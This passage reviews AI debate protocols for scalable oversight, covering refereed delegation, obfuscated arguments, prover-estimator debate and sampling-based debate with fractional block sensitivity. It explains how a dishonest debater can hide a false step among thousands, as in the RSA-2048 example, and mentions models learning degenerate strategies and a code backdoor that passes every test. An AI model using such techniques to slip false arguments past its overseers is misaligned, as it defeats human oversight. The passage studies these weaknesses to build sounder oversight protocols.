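The honest debater must also predict how people would answer, and in the random version these predictions must be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overstate AI systems' ability to do this. They leave open whether the theorems can hold for debaters that know human judgement only approximately.

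The theorems allow the dishonest debater to be much stronger than the honest one, so they don't require two equally capable AI systems, which Chen and colleagues doubt developers can count on having. The honest debater only has to carry out the task and predict the judgements in it, but for some tasks even this is very demanding. Brown-Cohen and Irving mention Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him enormous power through a few key phrases, which the legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. To catch such a phrase, the other debater would need to know the law about as well as Moses did.

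### The conditions of refereed delegation

Doubly-efficient debate is closer to refereed delegation than the 2018 version was, because the honest party only has to do a feasible amount of work. The conditions that allow refereed delegation to give an exact verdict carry over to different degrees:

| Condition | Refereed delegation | Doubly-efficient debate |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed program | Machine code | Instructions in ordinary language, or a plan that A proposes and defends |
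| Deterministic steps | Required | Required in Theorems 5.1, 5.3 and 7.1. Theorems 6.2 and 7.2 allow random answers if K is small |
| Commitment to earlier states | Hashes of the machine's memory | A's written record, and copies that can't see later messages |
| A cheap final check | The referee executes one instruction | A person answers one question, or millions of people do if answers vary |
| One honest party able to redo the work | It runs the program again | It follows the instructions and predicts the human answers |

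Debate gives a stronger guarantee that debaters keep their commitments, because a debater that has written everything down can't change it later, however much computing power it has. Copies give the same protection only if they are independent. A copy that could infer from a question how the debate had developed might adjust its answer to fit.

The agreed program causes more trouble because its instructions can be ambiguous. Two servers can't disagree about what "add" means, since the processor's manual defines it, but two debaters can disagree about whether "clear methodological flaws" includes a small sample. In the theorems, this is one more question for the oracle, which does no harm if everyone would answer it the same way. But if half the experts read the phrase one way and half the other, an honest A has to state a probability near 50% for every study with a small sample. Whether each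 of those studies counts then depends on the random numbers, although the researcher could have settled it by adding one sentence to her plan.

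## Obfuscated arguments: flaws that neither side can locate

An AI system might solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full argument has a million steps, but a recursive debate is much shorter because the debaters expand only the steps they dispute. Alice writes down her 1,000 steps and Bob picks one he considers false. Alice explains that step in 1,000 smaller ones, and Bob picks one of those for the judge to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this shortcut depends on Bob knowing which step is false.

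In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. The argument has so many steps, and so few false ones, that a random search would almost certainly miss the flaw. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

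A dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who defends it and another who insists it contains an error somewhere. Checking a step rarely distinguishes the two cases, because almost every step of an obfuscated argument is also correct.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

The problem came up in the same experiments at OpenAI that led to cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. Two people who understood the physics debated each question, one defending the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten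 minutes. To find judges who could reason well but didn't know the subject, they later required candidates to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

Free-text debates didn't work reliably, even with able judges and about an hour per debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The team therefore divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

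Dishonest debaters found ways around these rules too, and the team kept adding new ones:

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Making true claims that together give a false impression | The debate can turn to whether the claims support the answer |
| Changing what a word means | Cross-examination |
| Returning to the same question forever | A debater gives up part of its score to choose where the debate goes next |
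| Claiming 99.99% certainty when 98% is right | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for wins |
| Using two claims when the opponent knows only that one of them is false | The opponent rates each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true |

The rules that combined all these changes still didn't stop obfuscated arguments. Cross-examination, for instance, catches debaters who change their story, but a debater can make an obfuscated argument without changing any of it.

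One example was a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. She was confident that, without friction, the water would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue for the wrong answer, that higher pressure in one pipe would make its water squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but the team wanted the verdict to depend on one small claim, not on the judge weighing two large arguments against each other.

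As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments were also hard to judge. Two of them contained about 30 claims each when less than half had been expanded. The debaters' probabilities for the final claims were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

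This evidence consists of worked examples, without win rates. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### How to hide one false step among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for building obfuscated arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that she and Bob both consider 50% likely, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
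2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second claim fails because F is false. If A is false, the first claim fails, while the second counts as true because logicians treat any if-then statement with a false condition as true. Bob doesn't know whether A is true, so he has a 50% chance of attacking the false claim.

Alice can then split each claim in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and Bob has about a 0.1% chance of reaching it.

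In a physics debate, Alice would look for subclaims that sound like ones an honest debater would make and that have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. If she keeps doing this, she either ends up defending something true or collects enough false assumptions to argue for almost anything.

The recipe may not work for every false claim. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that Alice has to spread a small chance of error over many steps, and suggested that this is often hard.

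### A number that both sides know is composite

Prime numbers make it easy to spread the error. A composite number is a product of smaller whole numbers, and the Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that a number is composite without finding its factors. It builds on Fermat's rule that dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1 if n is an odd prime. For n = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

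RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can use the Miller-Rabin test to show that it is composite in a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a feasible time. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Any composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root, which for RSA-2048 is about 1.6 × 10^308. Alice divides this range into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor.

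Alice and Bob have both run the test, so they know that one of Alice's ten claims is false. Bob doesn't know which interval contains the factor, so he guesses. Alice then divides the interval he picked into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. She chooses the boundaries so that each interval is about equally likely to contain the factor, which stops him from improving his odds by picking the likeliest one.

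The chance that Bob's chosen interval contains the factor is 10% after one round and one in a million after six. After about 308 rounds a single number remains, and the chance that it is the factor is roughly 1 in 10^308. The judge divides RSA-2048 by that number, gets a remainder and rules for Alice. With 1,000 intervals per round, the debate would take a third as many rounds, but Bob would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing correctly in each, so his overall chance would stay the same.

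Something similar can happen with ordinary sums. In the debate about whether there are 26 primes up to 100, Bob could always tell which part had the false count. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly only in small blocks and have to estimate anything larger. Suppose these blocks contain about a million numbers, and both debaters know the correct total for a trillion. Alice overstates the total by 1,000. Each time the range is halved, she estimates the count in both halves and splits the remaining excess evenly between them, so neither figure looks suspicious. After 20 halvings, the debate has reached one of about a million blocks, and only about 1,000 of them have a false count, so Bob reaches a false one about 0.1% of the time.

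### Why two servers avoid the problem

In refereed delegation, both servers run the same program, so the honest server can find the lie by comparing the other server's record with its own. Bob's complete record of the Miller-Rabin test proves the opposite of Alice's answer, but no line of it corresponds to any line of her argument, so he can't use it to tell whether her seventh interval contains a factor.

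If Alice and Bob both had to run the Miller-Rabin test, any lie Alice told would have to be about one of its steps, and Bob would find it immediately. If both had to divide RSA-2048 by every number up to its square root, a correct record would show the factor, but neither could finish the work. Refereed delegation rules out this second case by requiring a program that the honest server can complete, and doubly-efficient debate does so by having Alice write everything out. In a recursive debate, Alice chooses how to divide up the question, and she can choose a way that leaves Bob with a much harder problem than the original.

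### Must an argument stand because nobody refuted it?

The case against recursive debate depends on four claims:

1. The debaters have limited computing power.
2. A dishonest debater can cheaply build a false argument whose flaws neither side can find.
3. The judge accepts an argument if the opponent can't point to a flaw.
4. The honest debater can't convince the judge that failing to find a flaw proves little.

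Computing power is certainly limited. The claim that Alice can hide a flaw with little computation holds for prime numbers, provided that factoring is as hard as it appears, but how often it holds elsewhere is unclear. In the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter suggested that weak versions of the problem are common in tasks such as "find the best X", where Alice may know that more work would produce a better answer. Giving Bob more computing time usually solves that problem, because he can then find the better answer. The extra time doesn't help with RSA-2048, because finding a factor takes enormously more computation than knowing that one exists.

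The OpenAI debates had a rule that judges accept an argument nobody has refuted, but designers can change it. If judges instead reject any long argument that might hide a flaw, the protocol stays sound but is no longer complete, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by saying that it must be wrong somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge should trust an argument only if random checks would have found any flaw in it. Random checks can do this if the argument is short, or if its conclusion can be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong, as with the robust computations that Chen and colleagues study. Later protocols build on arguments of this kind. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough.

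This falls far short of PSPACE. If the debaters run in polynomial time, they say, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of questions for which every yes answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time referee can check using coin tosses.

The honest debater may still be able to shift the burden of proof. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the prime number example to defeat debate, because Bob could explain that checking a proof of the Miller-Rabin test is much easier than factoring. Alice should have been able to find any error in his proof, but nobody would expect him to find the factor hidden in her intervals. But mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. In physics, an expert may distrust an argument because it approaches the problem in a way that usually gets messy. That suspicion comes from solving many problems, so a judge who hasn't solved them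 can't check it.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a test that doesn't rely on the judge's trust. Bob secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Because he knows the answer, he can show that the copy is wrong if it claims to know the answer but doesn't. The test works only if Bob can create questions with hidden answers, called trapdoor questions, that the copy can't distinguish from questions that arise in the debate.

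Bob can't always do this. If the question is which string has a given hash, he can pick a string and compute its hash. But for the proof-of-work puzzles that cryptocurrencies use, he would have to search for a solution himself. One reader also asked why the copy couldn't answer "I don't know". According to the reply, this would count against Alice only if the invented question were about as hard as the real one, and nobody on the project knew how to state that assumption precisely enough to make the protocol work.

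### Looking for obfuscation in language models

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to show language models winning debates with obfuscated arguments. This is weak evidence that they can't, because the debates so far have given them little opportunity. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) defended assigned statements that were hard because they required specialist knowledge rather than many steps of reasoning.

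The closest attempt is *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), which trained small language models to debate under a protocol designed to prevent obfuscation. Guan and Hou report that the models learned degenerate strategies, such as exploiting their opponent's weaknesses, instead of truthful arguments. But the questions were about passages any competent reader could understand, and the models, with only about a billion parameters, may have been too weak to debate well.

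*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes almost the reverse difficulty. The judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer to a problem is correct. The answer may be right even if the judge or Bob finds a flaw in her reasoning, so they may have to solve the problem themselves.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes avoiding obfuscated arguments as an active area of research. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think debate training is likely to lead to such arguments in some settings, because they emerged in the human experiments. The people in those experiments deliberately looked for ways to beat the rules, and training a model to win debates would also reward any trick that works.

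## Arguments that survive small errors

Alice can pass off RSA-2048 as a prime because Bob wins only if he names the interval that contains a factor. He can't do that, but he knows that one of her ten claims is false, and he could say so by giving each a 10% chance of being the false one. Two newer protocols let Bob win with this weaker knowledge, but they also penalise an honest Alice if her conclusion depends on every subclaim being right.

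### Betting against Bob's probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their protocol prover-estimator debate. Alice is the prover, who answers the question and splits her answer into subclaims. Bob is the estimator, who only gives probabilities, starting with one for the main claim. Each round then works as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
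2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule determines how the claim's truth depends on theirs, for example that all of them must be true.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a result for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", her reward is the result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", it is the reverse, and if she said "about right", it is zero.
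5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the random draw. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Bob knows that RSA-2048 is composite, so he assigns probability 0 to Alice's claim that it is prime. He then says that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim is therefore 90% likely to be true, but all ten are never true together, which fits his 0 for the main claim. If he treated the subclaims as independent, all ten would be true with probability 0.9^10, about 35%, and Alice could earn 0.35 on average by saying that his 0 was too low.

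Now suppose the next round is the last, and a person can look up whether the interval Alice chose contains a factor. If she says Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Under the rules of the earlier recursive debates, she would have won nine times out of ten at this point.

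More rounds don't help her. When she splits the chosen interval into ten smaller ones, Bob gives each a 1% chance of containing the factor, and her bets still average zero. She would also get a small bonus at the start if her answer matched a random draw from Bob's first probability, but Bob gave "prime" no chance, so she doesn't get it.

Alice could still profit if she had built the number herself from two primes, because she would know which interval contains a factor. She would choose that interval, say that 90% is too high and gain 0.9. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced the protocol to other alignment researchers, and one of them asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models with the same knowledge. A much stronger Alice, or a very different one, could make arguments that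 Bob can't defend against.

### How far a small error can spread

The protocol must also protect an honest Alice from a lying Bob. Suppose she makes a true claim and Bob gives it a probability of 20%, which is 80 percentage points too low. If he then gave accurate probabilities for the subclaims, the draw would contradict his 20% and Alice would collect her reward. So he has to spread the lie over the subclaims.

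Bob can easily hide a large error if a claim requires all of 1,000 subclaims to be true. Suppose they are all true, but Bob says there is an 80% chance that one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. His probability for each subclaim is then off by only 0.08 percentage points, so Alice has almost no error to point to in any one of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. A split is ρ-stable if small errors in the subclaims cause an error at most ρ times as large in the conclusion:

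if P[subclaim i has the wrong answer] ≤ ε for every i, then P[the conclusion is wrong] ≤ ρ × ε

Here P refers to Bob's probabilities, and the condition must hold however he combines the errors. For the claim with 1,000 necessary subclaims, ρ is 1,000. If ρ is 4 and Bob lies by 80 points about the main claim, he must be off by at least 20 points on some subclaim. If he keeps the lie consistent, he must be off by at least 5 points somewhere in the next round and at least 1.25 points in the one after that.

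Alice follows the largest error. The stakes increase by a factor of ρ each round, so Bob loses as much for a small error late in the debate as for a large one at the beginning. With three rounds of splitting, the first round has a weight of 1/64 and the final human judgement a weight of 1. Alice gains 0.8/64 = 0.0125 if Bob switches to the truth immediately, and at least 0.0125 from the final judgement if he lies until a person judges the last claim. His lie about the main claim reduces her expected bonus by only 0.8/256, about 0.003, so he never benefits from lying.

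### The correction of July 2026

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint. The preprint defined stability using Bob's conditional probabilities, his probability for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. It counted his errors as small only if all of these probabilities were close to the truth, even after combinations of answers that almost never came up. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true without conditioning on the earlier answers.

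The difference matters when Bob's errors are correlated. Suppose Alice makes three true subclaims, and the conclusion follows if at least two are true. Bob assigns 97% probability to all three being true and 1% to each of the three cases in which exactly two are false. Each subclaim is false in two of those cases, so his probability for it is off by 2 percentage points. The conclusion fails in all three, so his probability for the conclusion is off by 3 points.

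If all of Bob's conditional probabilities had to be within 2 points of the truth, the conclusion could be off by only about 0.12 points. But some of them are off by more than that. Once the first subclaim has come out false, he gives the second a 50% chance of being false as well. Alice sees such a large error in only 3% of draws. In the other 97%, the largest error she can point to is 2 points, which is less than the error in the conclusion.

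The preprint required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank between the subclaims and the conclusion. With marginal probabilities, this is impossible for any conclusion that wrong answers could overturn, because Bob can put all his errors into a single scenario. If he says that all three subclaims are false together with probability 2%, the conclusion is off by 2 points as well. The new definition therefore lets errors grow at each level, by at most a factor of ρ.

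### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.1 describes debates about questions of length n, with d rounds of splitting and q subclaims per round. V is Alice's total reward, and E[V] is its average.

The completeness part assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her splits are ρ-stable, each for at least a share 1 − γ of the questions. For at least a share 1 − 2γ of them, she can then make sure that, whatever Bob does,

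E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

The soundness part requires no stability. For every strategy that Alice might use and every η > 0, Bob has a strategy that achieves, on average over the questions,

E[V] ≤ P[Alice's answer is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η

Bob's strategy is a circuit that can consult a copy of Alice at every gate. Its size is at most a constant times

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256. An Alice who lies on a fifth of the questions earns at most 0.8/256 + η, so η must be below 0.2/256 for her to lose by lying. Bob's work then includes a factor of 1/η², which is more than 1.6 million.

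The factor 2^(3q) comes from how the proof constructs Bob, who only needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the true ones. The construction starts by treating all 2^q combinations of answers as equally likely. As long as Alice could run a test that separates Bob's probabilities from the true answers by at least δ on average, the construction adjusts his probabilities to defeat it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this ends with a circuit whose size grows with 2^(2q)/δ². Writing out a probability for each of the 2^q combinations contributes the remaining factor of 2^q. Alice can then gain less than 2δ per round, and setting δ to η/(2d + 1) gives the factor d²/η².

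With q = 10 subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, and with q = 99 it is about 2.5 × 10^89, so the protocol is feasible only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find Bob's strategy, because every adjustment uses the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether natural assumptions would allow a faster construction. In practice, training would have to find a good strategy for Bob, which Guan and Hou didn't achieve with their small models.

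### Sampling a subclaim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, an AI agent claims in a social science paper that a statistical assumption is justified. The parties agree to accept the assumption if most of the relevant published studies are correct and support it. Alice lists 99 studies and says which ones qualify.

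Suppose she says that 66 do. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 qualify, so she has lied about at least 17 of the 66. Without knowing anything about the studies, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of picking a lie. For large numbers of studies with two thirds in favour, the minimum chance is about 1/4.

If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 qualify, a single lie may reverse the conclusion. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. To avoid this, the protocol lets him object that Alice's argument is too sensitive.

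The full protocol has a fixed limit on sensitivity:

1. Alice states an answer to the question.
2. She splits the current claim into q subclaims and states an answer to each. If the agreed rule doesn't derive her answer to the current claim from these, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it exceeds the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The debate continues with this subclaim.
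5. After d rounds of splitting, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer, and Bob wins otherwise.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. If 66 of 99 studies are in favour, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block.

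The calculation gives every answer i a weight tᵢ of at least 0, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible total weight:

ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + ... + t_q), where the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1

If 66 of 99 studies are in favour, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get 0, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. If two thirds of a very large number of studies are in favour, ρ is close to 4. If only 50 of 99 are in favour, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50.

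An equivalent definition gives weights to the blocks instead. Each sensitive block S gets a weight w_S of at least 0, and for every answer, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1. The largest possible total weight is again ρ. A liar can use these weights to spread her errors over many blocks so that no single answer looks suspicious, as Bob did with the three pairs. This is why a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove.

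The same 99 studies can give very different values, depending on the rule and on Alice's answers:

| Rule | Alice's answers | Smallest change that reverses the conclusion | ρ | Bob's chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most studies must qualify | All 99 do | Any 50 | 1.98 | At least 51% |
| Most studies must qualify | 66 do | Any 17 of the 66 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| Most studies must qualify | 50 do | Any one of the 50 | 50 | At least 2% |
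| All studies must qualify | All 99 do | Any one | 99 | At least 1% |
| All studies must qualify | Study 12 doesn't | Study 12 | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, Alice argues that the claim is false because of study 12. If she is wrong, she must have lied about that study, so Bob knows where to look. A counterexample is therefore much easier to defend than a claim that no counterexample exists.

### Why Bob catches a lie with probability ρ^(−d)

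Suppose Alice answered the current claim wrongly but passed both checks. Let E be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly.

E can't be empty, because her conclusion is wrong and the agreed rule gives the right conclusion whenever all the answers to the subclaims are right. Reversing her answers in E makes all the answers right, which changes the conclusion. So E is a sensitive block, and its weights add up to at least 1.

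Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the total weight, and the total weight is at most the limit ρ. His chance of picking a subclaim in E is therefore

(sum of the weights in E)/(sum of all weights) ≥ 1/ρ

If he does, the next round again starts with a wrong answer from Alice, and the same argument applies. The chance that he picks a wrong answer in all d rounds is at least (1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d), and in that case a person rejects her last answer. If she fails a check along the way, she loses sooner.

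An honest Alice who has a sufficiently robust argument and can answer its subclaims never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, and 293 debates give him at least a 99% chance of catching it. Each debate takes one human judgement, and Alice has to answer 3 × 99 = 297 subclaims in it. Checking the complete argument would take 99^3 = 970,299 human judgements, one for each subclaim at the lowest level.

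| | What it counts | q = 99, ρ = 4, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| q^d | Lowest-level subclaims in the full argument | 970,299 |
| ρ^d | Debates needed to catch a lie once on average, at worst | 64 |

This guarantee holds for each question, whereas Theorem 6.1 only limits Alice's average reward over many questions. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Bob's computation also no longer includes 2^(3q) calls to Alice.

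The proof doesn't rely on Bob knowing the subject. He has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he doesn't need an opinion about any of them. For a simple majority vote, a short computer program could do his job. The robust computations that Chen and colleagues check with a single prover are a related case, since a tolerance of 1% means ρ is at most 100.

### Why sampling can't do much better

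Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can beat theirs by more than a constant factor if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. For the proof, they make the checking side as strong as they can. Alice reveals the whole tree of subclaims, and an honest Bob works with the judge to ask up to m questions about the lowest-level subclaims, choosing each after hearing the previous answers.

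Suppose the person's answers support Alice's conclusion. We can work out how likely Bob and the judge are to ask about each lowest-level subclaim. Now imagine a second person who gives the opposite answers on one sensitive block and the same answers on everything else, which reverses the conclusion. Bob and the judge can tell the two people apart only by asking about something in the block.

Let R be the fractional block sensitivity of the whole tree. If we draw a block at random in proportion to the weights w_S, each subclaim is in it with probability at most 1/R. The m questions that Bob and the judge ask therefore hit the block at most m/R times on average. At least one block is hit no more often than this average, and we can choose it as the block on which the two people disagree. The probability that Bob and the judge accept the claim then differs by at most m/R between the two people.

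Sensitivity multiplies from level to level. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is a block at the top level that receives at most 1/ρ of the attention, and within each of its subclaims there is again a block that receives at most 1/ρ of what remains. After d levels, R is at least ρ^d. To be right with probability 1 − ε about both people, Bob and the judge need

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

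questions. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error of 1%, they need at least 63, compared with the 293 that repeated debates use.

The proof assumes that the lowest-level questions are all different, since one answer would settle them all if they were the same. It also treats the person as a black box whose opinion on one question reveals nothing about the others, so the second person is always possible. A real lawyer who rejects one clause would probably reject similar clauses too, and a protocol that used this could do better. Li and colleagues conclude that progress beyond their protocol requires relaxing the black-box assumption. They consider it implausible that anyone could use the internal structure of human judgement as the proof of IP = PSPACE uses the structure of a formula, but they think some weaker assumption might help.

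### Fragile transcripts and honest servers

By this measure, the computations in refereed delegation are as fragile as possible. The final result is guaranteed to be right only if every step in the transcript is right, so the transcript's correctness is an AND of all its steps, and ρ is 2^40 for 2^40 steps. The halving search gives the same total, because each of its 40 rounds splits the claim into two halves that must both be correct. That makes ρ = 2 per round, and the product over all rounds is 2^40. If the honest server chose halves by tossing a coin, it would reach the false step about once in 1.1 trillion disputes.

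The honest server has its own correct record, so it doesn't have to guess. This is consistent with the lower bound, which includes Bob's lookups as well as the judge's, because the server has carried out all 2^40 steps.

Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for an argument with q^d lowest-level subclaims, but the debaters' work would grow with q^d. In the example with 99 studies per round, the debaters can go through all 970,299 subclaims and ask a person once, or sample and ask a person 293 times. Going through every subclaim works even for fragile arguments. Sampling works only if ρ is small, but the debaters never have to produce the whole argument.

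Sampling is also still possible when nobody can find the error. In the RSA example, Bob can't locate the interval that contains the factor, but he can see that Alice's claim needs all ten intervals to be free of factors. This means ρ = 10, so Alice loses immediately if the limit on ρ is 4.

### True claims that depend on every step

An honest Alice would lose in the same way if she used this argument for a number that really is prime, because Bob's objection concerns only the form of the argument. She would need a more robust argument or a higher limit. But raising the limit from 4 to 100 lowers Bob's guaranteed chance of catching a lie in a three-round debate from 1 in 64 to 1 in a million.

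Many important arguments have this form. A mathematical proof with 1,000 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000. A program may contain thousands of functions, any of which could cause it to fail, and a contract is safe only if it has no harmful clause. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes objected that the preprint's definition of stability ruled out every argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need all their steps. The corrected definition lets Alice use such arguments if the limit is high enough, but they still take a lot of computation.

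Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it solved her original examples. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, meaning how to accept honest arguments that look as if they might hide a flaw. She hoped for a protocol that could detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know where to look for any flaw. Such a protocol could accept long, fragile arguments when Bob is in the honest server's position. Neither new protocol does this, and Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could help.

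A single fragile step does less damage under the corrected definition. UK AISI, writing about the 2025 version, warned that most real computations have at least one such step. For instance, Alice may have to interpret a vague question before she presents her evidence, and a wrong interpretation makes all of the evidence worthless. When ρ had to be below 1, one such step was enough to make a split unstable. Now it adds only 1 to ρ. If the conclusion requires both a correct interpretation and a majority of the 99 studies, 66 of which are in favour, ρ rises from 3.9 to 4.9, and Bob checks the interpretation about a fifth of the time.

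Brown-Cohen and Irving also proposed stabilising fragile arguments by having Alice support each human judgement with several independent pieces of evidence and take the majority. John von Neumann proposed a similar way to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Like spot checks, this doesn't help with a contract in which all 1,000 passages must be right. Taking five votes on each passage even raises ρ from 1,000 to 5,000/3, or about 1,667, because three false votes can reverse a majority. Redundancy lowers ρ when the independent evidence supports the conclusion as a whole, as the 99 studies do.

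Even then, someone has to establish that the evidence is independent. Fifty studies that rely on the same faulty survey are worth little more than one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their protocol can't check for independence, and that safety depends on it when Alice uses voting to achieve stability. In other cases, an unstable argument only makes an honest Alice lose her reward and doesn't help a dishonest one.

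Both papers defend the restriction by arguing that fragile arguments deserve suspicion when they rest on human judgement. Li and colleagues call it a very natural restriction for claims of this kind. Scientists already apply a similar standard in meta-analyses, where they drop one study at a time to see whether the overall result changes. The caffeine review also supports the restriction, since a debater who predicts each of its 800 expert answers with 99.9% accuracy is still more likely than not to get at least one wrong.

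This worry doesn't apply when the steps are exact. A processor can add two numbers billions of times without a mistake, so a result that depends on every addition can still be trustworthy. The same is true of a mathematical proof in Lean, where a program can check every step. The defence is therefore strongest for questions like whether caffeine helps students learn, where the evidence is uncertain and comes from many sources.

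The case for relying on such arguments is weaker for code and contracts, where the fragility comes from the world rather than from a badly built argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could support her code with many tests, so that it probably works even if Bob doubts any one of them. A thousand passed tests are good evidence that a program usually does what its users expect, but the program could pass them all even if Alice has hidden a back door that opens only for one particular password.

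## The last step: a human judgement instead of a machine instruction

Every protocol described so far reduces a large dispute to a small question whose answer decides the winner. In refereed delegation, the referee answers it by executing an instruction, such as adding 17 and 25. In debate, a person usually answers it, and has to judge something such as whether a clause protects a client. Most of the theorems assume the answer is right in both cases. This assumption is safe for addition, but a person's judgement about a clause can go wrong in ways that executing an instruction can't.

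### Five properties of a machine instruction

The table lists five properties that make a machine instruction a good way to end a dispute. For each property, it gives a question that lacks it but that a debate could end on.

| Property of the final check | Adding 17 and 25 | A debate question without the property |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is the same every time | 42 on every run | Does study 217 have a clear methodological flaw? Three in four experts think so. |
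| Framing doesn't matter | 42, whichever server disputes the step | Is this operation safe enough to recommend? A doctor may agree after reading that 90% of patients survive, and disagree after reading that 10% die. |
| The terms have a fixed meaning | The processor's manual defines "add" | Did the landlord give reasonable notice? One judge thinks two weeks is enough, and another wants two months. |
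| No wider context is needed | The access log lists everything the instruction reads | Must the supplier deliver by 1 March? Clause 12 requires it, but clause 48 lets the supplier change the date. |
| The answer defines what is correct | The right result is whatever the agreed instruction produces | Can this program crash? A judge who has read the code may think it can't, and it may crash anyway. |

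The parties can settle some of these questions in advance. They can agree that reasonable notice means 30 days, or show the judge clause 48 together with clause 12. But nobody can list everything that affects the meaning of a clause, whereas an access log provides such a list for an instruction. The judge may learn about clause 48 only if the honest debater finds it and gets a chance to mention it.

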